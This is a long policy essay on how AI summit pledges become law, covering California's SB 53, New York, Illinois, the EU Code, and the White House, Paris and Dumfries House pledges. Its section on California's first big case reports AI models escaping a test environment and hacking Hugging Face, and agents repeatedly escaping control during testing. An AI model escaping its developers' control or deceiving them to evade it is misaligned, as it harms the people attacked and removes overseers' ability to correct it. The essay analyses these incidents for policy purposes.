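A ministry that finds a promising tool still needs to know whether it is safe in local conditions. The Trusted AI Commons, a shared repository proposed at New Delhi, is meant to help with this. Before signing a contract for a chatbot, a hospital could test it on health questions from the repository in its patients' language and have doctors mark the answers. If the chatbot failed, the hospital could ask the supplier to fix it or buy something else, and it would have more influence over the supplier than after signing.

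In April 2026 Singh and colleagues still described the repository as a proposal. Even if the repository held many tests, a small hospital would need people who can run them and interpret the results. Singh and colleagues note that evaluation is expensive and that mostly large technology companies and government institutes can do it. They suggest that Switzerland use the Geneva summit to discuss an international institution for independent audits of AI models, along the lines of CERN, the European physics laboratory. Such an institution would suit poorer countries better than a repository of tests, but it would need funding.

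### From the summit to a courtroom

Adalat AI shows that a tool can spread far even though outsiders may learn little about its effects. Judges and court staff use it directly, but the people whose cases pass through the courts have the most at stake, and they usually have no say in which software a court buys. A shorter wait for a hearing could help them a great deal, but an error in a court document could make them lose a case.

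Singh and colleagues present Adalat AI as a proven model that other countries can adopt. They do not report how many courtrooms use it, how much time it saves or how often it makes mistakes, and they cite no independent evaluation. Anthropic's work with Adalat AI does not provide this information, because it concerns tests of Claude rather than of the tools a court has installed.

Researchers could evaluate Adalat AI fairly without much difficulty by comparing delays in similar courts with and without the tools, and checking a random sample of documents in each language for errors. Until someone does this, Adalat AI should be classed as "adopted", even if it is working well.

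### Why free tools need no enforcement

A company may already want what a free tool offers, while a pledge may commit it to something it would prefer not to do. Every platform has to deal with spam and fraud, and a small one cannot easily afford to write its own rules engine. Once Discord had written Osprey, letting Bluesky use it cost very little, and no government had to check whether Bluesky was keeping a promise.

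The arrangement can also partly sustain itself. According to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*, ROOST's partners agreed to use its tools and contribute their improvements. When one company fixes a fault, everyone who installs the new version gets the fix. Free code is also harder to withdraw than a promise. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment by publishing a new policy, but Bluesky could keep running Osprey even if Discord left ROOST.

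It would still need people to maintain it, and ROOST has made reliability and easier installation its priorities for the second half of 2026. Free software also does not replace the employees who write platforms' rules and review difficult cases, and Platformer notes that platforms have been laying off safety staff since 2023.

The companies with the weakest safeguards do not have to adopt these tools. ROOST's website lists neither X nor Meta among its partners. A free filter would probably not have prevented Grok's images of undressed strangers, because xAI already had the means to stop them.

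A company that installs the tools still decides what they enforce. Osprey applies whatever rules a platform writes, and gpt-oss-safeguard classifies content under whatever policy it is given. With Meta's 2025 rulebook as its policy, such a model could have let a chatbot flirt with a child. ROOST can therefore do the most for platforms that want to protect their users but can't afford to. That describes many small companies, but not the companies behind the worst cases of the past two years.

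## When has a summit pledge become law, and whom does the law protect?

In most of the world, an AI company can drop its safety framework. The EU and California now require the largest developers to have one, and New York and Illinois will soon do the same. Companies and lawmakers had the idea before the Seoul summit, which probably helped to spread it. All four sets of rules are mainly about disasters. Someone who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot, or finds a faked nude of herself online, has to rely on other laws, which don't seem to have come from summits either.

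### One duty in four places

In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they have done so. Zhang and colleagues explain that signing the code is optional, but a developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the same obligations. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory needs a framework that sorts risks into tiers by measurable capability, with at least one tier that no current model has reached. It must also estimate when its models might pass the highest tier.

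California was next, with Governor Gavin Newsom signing SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects, including thresholds, protections, outside testing and the security of model weights. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, but the public cannot see these summaries.

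New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53, but the governor then negotiated changes that brought the act into line with California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the framework duties in the two laws as identical. The main differences are that New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates a state office that can write further rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that this office could require companies to publish more after an incident.

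Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, formally called the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its rules on incident reports and on a disclosure statement that developers must file with the state take effect on 1 January 2027, which people often give as the law's start date. The duty to have a framework begins a year later.

| | Companies covered | Framework duty begins | Highest fine | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
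|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Two days for the worst damage to infrastructure, five for serious security breaches |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | 15 days |
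| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 72 hours |

The three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that number. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a handful of models were above the states' threshold in 2026, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

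These states' laws can apply to companies that are based elsewhere and never signed a summit pledge. Crowell & Moring's lawyers think the laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use. Alibaba, for example, didn't sign the Seoul commitments, but it earns far more than $500 million a year. If it trains a model above the threshold and offers it to Californians, SB 53 should apply.

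Illinois also requires an annual audit, which no other American state does. From 2028, a large developer must pay an independent auditor to check whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the framework rules, including the duty to follow its own framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. These audits could produce the first good evidence of whether companies follow their frameworks, though only for the few companies large enough to need an audit.

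### How much of this came from Seoul?

The EU settled on a duty to assess and reduce severe risks months before any company signed the Seoul commitments, so the duty cannot have come from those commitments. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by December 2023. Ministers gave the Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened, and it entered into force in August 2024.

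But the Act doesn't tell developers to write a safety framework. That instruction came with the Code, which experts drafted between the autumn of 2024 and July 2025. The Code is the most plausible place to look for Seoul's influence. Article 56 of the Act told the drafters to take account of "international approaches", and by then sixteen companies had promised to publish frameworks with thresholds. But the drafters could also read the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written before Seoul, so the order of events fits direct borrowing from the companies as well as it fits influence from the summit.

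California's records show the origins of its law, SB 53, more clearly, and those origins mostly lie outside the summits. Senator Scott Wiener introduced an earlier and tougher bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. It would have made developers write and follow a safety protocol. Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice. They produced the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, where the approach behind SB 53 first appeared, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A California State Assembly committee analysis also attributes a set of amendments, including one on capability thresholds, to the experts' recommendations.

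In the opening of SB 53, lawmakers wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail. They cited the California Report but didn't mention Seoul or any other summit.

The summit could still have helped indirectly. It probably led several companies to write their first frameworks, and a dozen uneven frameworks were a stronger argument for a common legal standard than three would have been. Companies also find it harder to argue that a duty is unworkable when they have already promised to do much the same thing. I can't be sure, but without the Seoul summit, California would most likely have passed a similar law with somewhat more resistance from industry.

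The New York and Illinois laws add little evidence about the summit's influence. Illinois copied most of California's list of framework subjects word for word, and New York revised its bill to match. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois gave a domestic reason for signing his state's law, saying that Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to pass one (Springfield Business Journal).

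Meta's choices show how differently a company may treat a pledge and a rule backed by fines. It signed the Seoul pledge in 2024, but in July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's Code, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. That objection may be sincere, but Meta had accepted the Seoul text, which is at least as vague, when nobody could fine it.

### Breaking your own rules, with and without a law

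Suppose a company says in its framework that it will not release a model with strong abilities in biology until outside experts have tested its filters. A rival is about to launch, so the company releases its model a week before the tests are finished.

Under the Seoul commitments, this company has broken its promise to follow its own framework, but no official has the job of investigating. If a journalist or watchdog group notices, the company gets some bad press.

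California's attorney general can sue the company under SB 53, which sets a civil penalty for a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If the company also claimed at launch that it had followed the framework, that could be a second violation. The law allows a defence for statements made reasonably and in good faith, but that defence doesn't cover the early release itself.

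SB 53 also bars the company from retaliating against staff who deal with severe safety incidents if they report the early release to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The law does not extend this protection to reports made to outside evaluators, so it would not obviously have helped the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, whose dispute partly concerned their contacts with METR.

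The fine is small. A company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for a large developer, takes in $1 million in under 18 hours. If beating a rival by a week is worth more than that, the penalty alone won't stop an early release. Executives may worry more about the bad publicity a lawsuit would bring and the documents they would have to hand over. The EU's fines are much larger. A fine of 3% of turnover is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. But the European Commission has been able to impose these fines on these developers for only four months.

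According to Stelling and colleagues, it is also legally unsettled what counts as one violation. The early release in the example could be a single violation, or one for each day until the tests were finished. SB 53 ties the size of the fine to the severity of the violation but does not specify how to count violations.

A larger difficulty is that companies write the rules they have to follow. In February 2026, six weeks after SB 53 took effect, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for special safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety work. The group found no sign that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that a high cyber rating did not by itself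 trigger them. It also conceded that its wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026).

A court would have to decide what OpenAI had promised before it could decide whether OpenAI had broken the promise. That gives every developer a reason to make vague commitments. A company that commits to "consider" outside testing is unlikely to break that commitment, while one that promises a test by a named date can be sued for missing it. SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, so it leaves this advantage in place.

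OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control. In a second accusation in September, The Midas Project said the company had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This accusation should be easier to settle because anyone can check whether a document exists, which is not true of most of what frameworks contain.

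SB 53 also lets a company change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the reasons. The Seoul text has a similar clause on evolving approaches. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, but the change appears to have been lawful because the company published and explained its new policy. A developer that quietly deleted a threshold, as xAI did in 2025, would now be taking a legal risk.

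### California's first big case

The most serious AI incident of SB 53's first year did not clearly fit the law's reporting rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Two involve death or bodily injury, and the break-in injured nobody. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, which requires a disaster at least as large as the law describes. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A lawyer could argue that the break-in was of this fourth kind, but would have to show deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law exempts tests designed to provoke such behaviour.

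Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident and that Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, called this a mistake. The bill's history partly explains the gap. A California Legislature analysis lists late changes that limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, says lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill.

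Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, on 16 November 2026. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, names two legal grounds other than SB 53. Public nuisance is an old doctrine against endangering the public. California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful and deceptive business practices in general. SB 53 could still play a part, because that law lets the state sue over conduct that another statute forbids.

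Bonta alleges that OpenAI lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing and misled the public about safety. OpenAI responded that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major lab has found. It says it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the claims.

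Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he objects to. Under SB 53, he could have asked only for a fine. The older, general laws therefore offer the stronger remedies here, and they remain available because SB 53's duties add to existing law rather than replace it.

OpenAI had asked for a stronger SB 53 in August, a month after the break-in and a year after lobbying against the bill. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suspected that stricter rules would also benefit OpenAI by hindering its competitors. Both motives are possible, and the request should be judged by what it would require.

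### Fifty people or a billion dollars

In all three states, a catastrophic risk is the risk that a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

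Most of what has hurt people so far falls outside this definition. Suppose a popular chatbot tells patients to stop taking a heart medicine, and 200 of them die over six months after separate conversations. That is four times the threshold, but the deaths did not come from a single incident, and the chatbot did not help build a weapon, commit a listed crime or escape human control. SB 53 would not require the developer to plan for such deaths. Nor would it have required xAI to plan for Grok altering photographs to undress the people in them, however many millions of these images it made.

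The EU's Code is a little broader than the American laws. Zhang and colleagues list four kinds of risk that it singles out, including harmful manipulation of human behaviour, which has no counterpart in the American laws. A chatbot that systematically pushed vulnerable people towards harm might count as manipulation. But the Code deals with large-scale risks from the most capable models, so a single family would get little protection from it.

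Ordinary users can benefit from the state laws. If these laws prevent one attack on a hospital network or a bank, they will have helped many people. Developers must also publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving its intended uses, any general restrictions, the languages it supports and a way for the public to contact the developer. A developer can list Telugu without reporting how well the model's safeguards work in Telugu, although the language requirement resembles the New Delhi language pledge.

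The frontier AI laws of New York and Illinois expressly bar harmed users from suing under them. Under California's law, only the attorney general can seek fines, although WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's newsletter, notes that employees can sue over retaliation.

### The laws for everyday use

States have tended to write separate laws for everyday products. ZwillGen (2025) contrasts bills on frontier models with bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. The table lists four of the laws on everyday products and their origins.

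| Law | What it does for users | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Online Safety Act | Makes platforms tackle illegal content and protect children | A government paper of 2019; it became law a week before the Bletchley summit |
| Labelling rules in the EU AI Act | Chatbots must identify themselves as AI, and generators must mark what they make | A European Commission proposal of 2021 |
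| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies must tell users about generative AI and label its output | Bills that predate the Seoul summit; it passed in December 2024 |
| California's SB 243 on companion chatbots | Requires a plan for suicidal users and extra protection for minors | Concern about teenagers harmed after confiding in chatbots |

SB 243 is the most direct response to the harms that chatbot users have suffered. Since January 2026, companies offering companion chatbots in California have had to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might reasonably think otherwise, and have a procedure for conversations about suicide. A company that knows a user is a minor must also remind them to take a break at least every three hours and take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so a parent doesn't have to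 wait for the attorney general to act, and a company with thousands of violations could owe a large sum.

The law doesn't depend on how much computing power went into the model either. It applies to a small company that runs a companion app on a cheap rented model. Neither the Seoul commitments nor SB 53 would cover such a company.

Of the four laws, South Korea's is the most plausibly linked to a summit, since the country had hosted one seven months before its parliament voted. Hosting may have added some urgency, but Korean lawmakers had been working on AI bills for years, and many countries had been debating labels since well before the Seoul summit. The penalties are mild, at up to 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to collect them for at least the first year.

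Prosecutors also use general consumer law against everyday harm. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The state accuses the company of knowing that ChatGPT was dangerous, including to children, and seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable. The case doesn't depend on any AI statute or summit text. Consumer laws cover a lot of conduct, but they are usually enforced after someone has complained, whereas a rule like SB 243 sets requirements for a product before it launches.

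### Delay, override and the case for staying voluntary

European governments began to retreat from parts of the AI Act before applying them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Companies with existing image generators also got more time to start marking their images as AI-generated. The deadlines for frontier developers did not change, so the delays mainly affected the parts of the Act that ordinary people were most likely to notice.

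In the United States, the dispute is over who may regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a long ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding state laws generally takes an act of Congress. By July 2026 the federal government had not challenged California's or New York's frontier AI law, according to WSGR Data Advisor, whose lawyers think Illinois's law is more open to challenge because it requires audits. Barmann reports that a comprehensive federal bill, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic, was before Congress in November but had not passed.

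Companies reasonably complain that the same incident can have a 15-day reporting deadline in California and a 72-hour one in New York, and that paperwork takes engineers' time away from fixing the model. California, New York and Illinois all allow for a federal standard on incident reporting, but Illinois will accept one only if it also requires independent audits. A federal rule without audits would therefore not replace the Illinois law unless Congress overrode it.

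Defenders of voluntary commitments also argue that pledges can keep up with the technology while statutes cannot. SB 53's trouble with the Hugging Face break-in supports this argument, because a legislature has to amend a definition in a statute, while a company could rewrite one in its pledge in a day. A threshold of 10²⁶ calculations may soon cover models that nobody considers dangerous, or miss smaller ones that are dangerous.

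But SB 53 leaves nearly all the technical detail to the companies' own frameworks, which they can update whenever they like. The law fixes only the duties to have a framework, publish it and follow it, and these don't go out of date when a new model appears. The freedom to change voluntary commitments quickly also lets companies weaken them, and in 2026 leading companies used it mostly to weaken their promises to stop.

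*Trust but Verify* makes a better case for caution about detailed rules. It argues that regulators who act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait may act too late, so a law like SB 53 should first produce evidence. The study's contributors are close to the subject, and some have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Californian office that receives incident reports. From 1 January 2027, that office must start publishing anonymised summaries of incidents. By the same date, another state department must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered. That department has no duty to review the definition of a critical safety incident, the one that caused the trouble in July.

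## What makes a summit pledge likely to be carried out?

Most AI summit pledges are still not backed by law, so whether they are kept depends largely on how they are worded and who monitors them. Research on hundreds of promises that governments have made at other summits since the 1970s suggests that pledges are more likely to be kept when they say who will do what, and by when. Of three new AI pledges from autumn 2026, only the one signed at the White House has deadlines, and none states a penalty.

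### What the nuclear summits delivered

Between 2010 and 2016, leaders of about fifty countries met four times to discuss how to keep terrorists from getting material for a nuclear bomb. The joint statements from these Nuclear Security Summits were general and non-binding, much like AI summit declarations. But the hosts encouraged each country to bring a promise of its own, which diplomats called a "house gift". A country might offer to ratify a treaty or ship its highly enriched uranium abroad. At later summits, groups of countries made joint promises ("gift baskets"), and governments submitted reports on what they had done since the previous meeting.

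Ukraine's uranium pledge shows how this could work. In April 2010 Ukraine promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium before the next summit. The last shipment left for Russia in March 2012, days before leaders met in Seoul. One government was responsible for the promise, it had a deadline, and inspectors could check whether the uranium had gone. In return, the United States agreed to pay for a new research facility in Kharkiv.

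In 2016 the Obama White House counted more than 260 national pledges from the first three nuclear security summits and said that countries had carried out nearly three-quarters of them. That is the organiser's own count, and some of the pledges described work already under way. The summits also largely left out military stocks, which hold most of the world's weapons-usable material. Even so, more than a dozen countries got rid of all their highly enriched uranium in those years, which is hard to fake.

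Russia stayed away from the last Nuclear Security Summit, in 2016. The leaders who attended handed action plans to the UN, the International Atomic Energy Agency and other bodies, and a group of officials kept meeting. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that scores countries on nuclear security, found in its 2020 index that progress had slowed markedly, and in its 2023 index that conditions were getting worse in many countries. The end of the summits probably contributed, because ministries no longer had to find something for their leader to announce. But collapsing relations with Russia may also have contributed, as may the fact that countries had already done many of the easier removals of nuclear material.

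### Keeping score at the G7 and G20

For decades, researchers at the University of Toronto have scored how well members of the G7 and G20, two groups of large economies, keep their summit promises. They pick the most important commitments from each summit and look for evidence of what each member did to meet them before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for doing nothing or doing the opposite of what it promised. They average the scores and convert them to percentages, so that −1 becomes 0% and +1 becomes 100%.

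Suppose four of the G7 countries keep a promise (scoring 1 each), two make a start (0) and one does nothing (−1). The average is (4 + 0 − 1) ÷ 7 = 0.43, which converts to 71%, although only 57% of the countries kept the promise. Toronto's long-run averages are roughly 75% for the G7 and 70% for the G20, and readers often mistake them for the share of promises kept.

Compliance scores depend heavily on the method used. The economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels put compliance with the G7's economic promises from 1975 to 1989 at just under a third. Many of those promises were about results such as growth and inflation, which governments only partly control, while Toronto's analysts give credit for actions such as spending money or passing a law.

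The most practical finding is that deadlines help. After studying health promises made by the G8 (the G7 plus Russia), John Kirton and two colleagues at Toronto urged leaders in 2007 to define such promises better and give themselves one year to keep them. Related work suggests that involving an established international organisation, or having the responsible ministers meet, also helps, though the results vary by subject.

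The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance may only mean that governments promised what they were going to do anyway. This objection applies to all of this research, and especially to specific pledges, because it is easiest to be precise about a plan that already has a budget. Readers therefore need to consider how much a pledge required when they interpret a high compliance score.

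Of the signatories that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, six published a complete one, six published an incomplete one, and eight had none for severe risks. On the same scale, that is a rough score of 45%, or 50% if IBM and Samsung get partial credit for what they did publish. Both scores are well below the G7's average, even though keeping the promise took little more than staff time.

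### Why companies are a harder case

The leader who makes a promise at a G7 summit runs the government that has to carry it out. AI summits depend mostly on companies, which answer to shareholders and customers. A company may lose business by keeping a promise that a rival ignores, a risk that a country giving up its uranium doesn't usually face.

Companies also change more than countries do. xAI signed in Seoul as an independent company and is now part of SpaceX. Companies' products change too, sometimes every week. A single inspection might be enough to confirm that uranium has left Ukraine, but an AI pledge needs repeated checks because a chatbot that passes a safety test in March may run on a different model by June.

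Pledges are in one respect easier for companies to carry out than for governments, because companies don't need a parliament to ratify anything. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its flattering version of ChatGPT within days of noticing the problem. Companies therefore have less excuse than governments for delivering slowly.

### Six features to look for

The nuclear and G7 records, and what happened after Seoul, suggest that a pledge is more likely to be carried out if it has a named actor, a specific act, a deadline, published evidence, an outside checker and a consequence.

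Two pledges from the Seoul summit offer a useful comparison for the first three. Most companies published the frameworks they had promised, but the ministers never produced their common risk thresholds. Both were meant to be ready by the Paris summit, but each company was responsible for its own framework, while nobody in particular was responsible for the thresholds. The thresholds were also much harder to produce, so the lack of clear responsibility explains only part of the difference.

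Published evidence lets outsiders see whether a company has acted on its pledge, and the 2025 study of the White House pledges also recommended it. An outside checker can examine what the company would rather not publish. Companies also have more reason to keep a pledge when there are consequences, such as a fine or bad publicity for breaking it, or a reward like Ukraine's research facility for keeping it. These consequences matter most when the pledge is expensive to keep, which is also when a company has the most reason to reinterpret it.

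A company could name an actor, a date and an auditor in a pledge to do something trivial. But without these details, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a pledge was kept.

### The White House accord

Three pledges from autumn 2026 provide a test. None came from the AI summit series, although many of the same companies took part.

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg pitched the idea at a state dinner and then wrote the text. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but didn't sign.

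Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four "layers" of the accord. Each company will monitor its models for dangers in areas like cybersecurity and chemical threats, and make sure they don't hack into systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check them again. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports. The clause on hacking follows incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

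The accord had no dates at first. The White House set up a task force to follow up on it, and the task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

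These dates are an improvement, and in January anyone will be able to ask six companies for the name of their auditor. But a company can meet that deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing the work. The auditor will also assess only whether controls operate "as intended", so a filter designed to stop half of all requests for help with a cyberattack would pass if it stopped half. The full list of areas that the controls must cover isn't settled either, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

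Trump called the accord "morally binding", and safety advocates replied that this isn't the same as enforceable (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes the new deadlines as binding, but adds that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses one.

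Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. Duball, who quotes him in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, also notes that when asked about bad actors, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that normally pursues companies for misleading the public.

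### The Paris Call

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is separate from the Paris summit of February 2025. Counts of its signatories differ because the list was still growing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and says the declaration remains open. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Japan's Sakana AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral are on both lists.

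The wording changed as well. The Canadian version calls for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version adds "verification", as does the French presidency's text, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). That word matters most to anyone who wants to know whether companies keep their promises, but the signatories did not say who would verify what.

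The firmest promise is that developers will build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. An outsider could at least ask for a demonstration. Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Their promise on outside testing is much weaker, because they will support independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently allows no outside testing could argue that continuing to refuse it is consistent with its existing practices.

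Governments and companies also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. That could be valuable, especially for small countries without a testing institute. They only recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing warnings about serious incidents, and the text sets no date for any of its promises.

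The Paris Call sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA says it is too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September. After further confidential talks, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, published ten principles on 4 December. They include AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", human control, care for the environment and fair sharing of benefits.

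It isn't clear who is bound by the Dumfries House Principles on AI, or to what. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's own announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), makes the weaker claim that people from these companies and Amazon took part and contributed to the principles. According to the announcement, the principles set out values against which people can judge their choices, and are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

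By that standard, calling the principles a failed pledge would be unfair, but news reports have already presented them as safety commitments. Some of the people who welcomed them also saw what was missing. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said engineers would have to put them into practice by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, and by testing and monitoring it. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that the King hoped for "more rapid and practical implementation".

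| Feature | White House accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named actor | Six companies | Signatories, but many promises are shared between governments, researchers and companies | Unclear |
| Specific act | Yes for teams, auditors and meetings; no for the strength of controls | Shutdown mechanisms; little else | None announced |
| Deadline | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None | None announced |
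| Published evidence | A roadmap; audit reports go to the board | Non-sensitive test results, with no date | None announced |
| Outside checker | An auditor the company hires | Evaluators, "where appropriate" | None announced |
| Consequence | None stated | None stated | None announced |

### Do voluntary terms bring in reluctant companies?

Defenders of these texts argue that voluntary terms attract companies that would refuse binding ones, and that a weak promise from every company may be worth more than a strict one from the two or three that already take safety seriously. Zuckerberg told reporters that the White House accord "is a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open.

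Meta is the best evidence for this view. It turned down the EU's Code of Practice but signed the accord, which it reportedly wrote. A voluntary pledge can also lead to legislation. The accord itself includes the concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). California did roughly that with the frameworks companies had already written.

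But not every company joined, even though the terms were voluntary. Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Call, which had no penalties, and Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the accord. Companies seem to choose pledges partly by host and wording. OpenAI and Anthropic joined all three, but they are also the two developers backing a comprehensive federal bill, so their signatures are weak evidence of whether binding terms would have deterred them.

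The argument also applies only to the last of the six features. A voluntary pledge can still name a product, a date and someone to check compliance. If a company would refuse to include even those details, its signature on a vaguer pledge isn't worth much.

### Turning a principle into something checkable

Take the Dumfries House principle that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design". Nobody could show that a company had broken it. A version that applies it to a chatbot already in use might read like this:

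> By 30 April 2027, the company will pay an evaluator in which it has no financial interest to hold 1,000 test conversations with its public chatbot in each of ten named languages. In every conversation the simulated user will show signs of suicidal intent. The evaluator will publish the results for each language by 31 May. If more than 12 conversations in a language fail, the company will pass a retest within 60 days or show users of that language a warning until it does.

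The pledge would need a definition of failure narrow enough for clinicians to agree on, because they often disagreed about such replies in OpenAI's own study. A conversation might count as a failure if two clinicians agree that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, gave information about methods or ignored a plain statement of intent. Native speakers should write the scenarios, and many of the scenarios should be long enough to show whether the safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. The evaluator should use ordinary accounts so that the company can't recognise the test and treat it differently.

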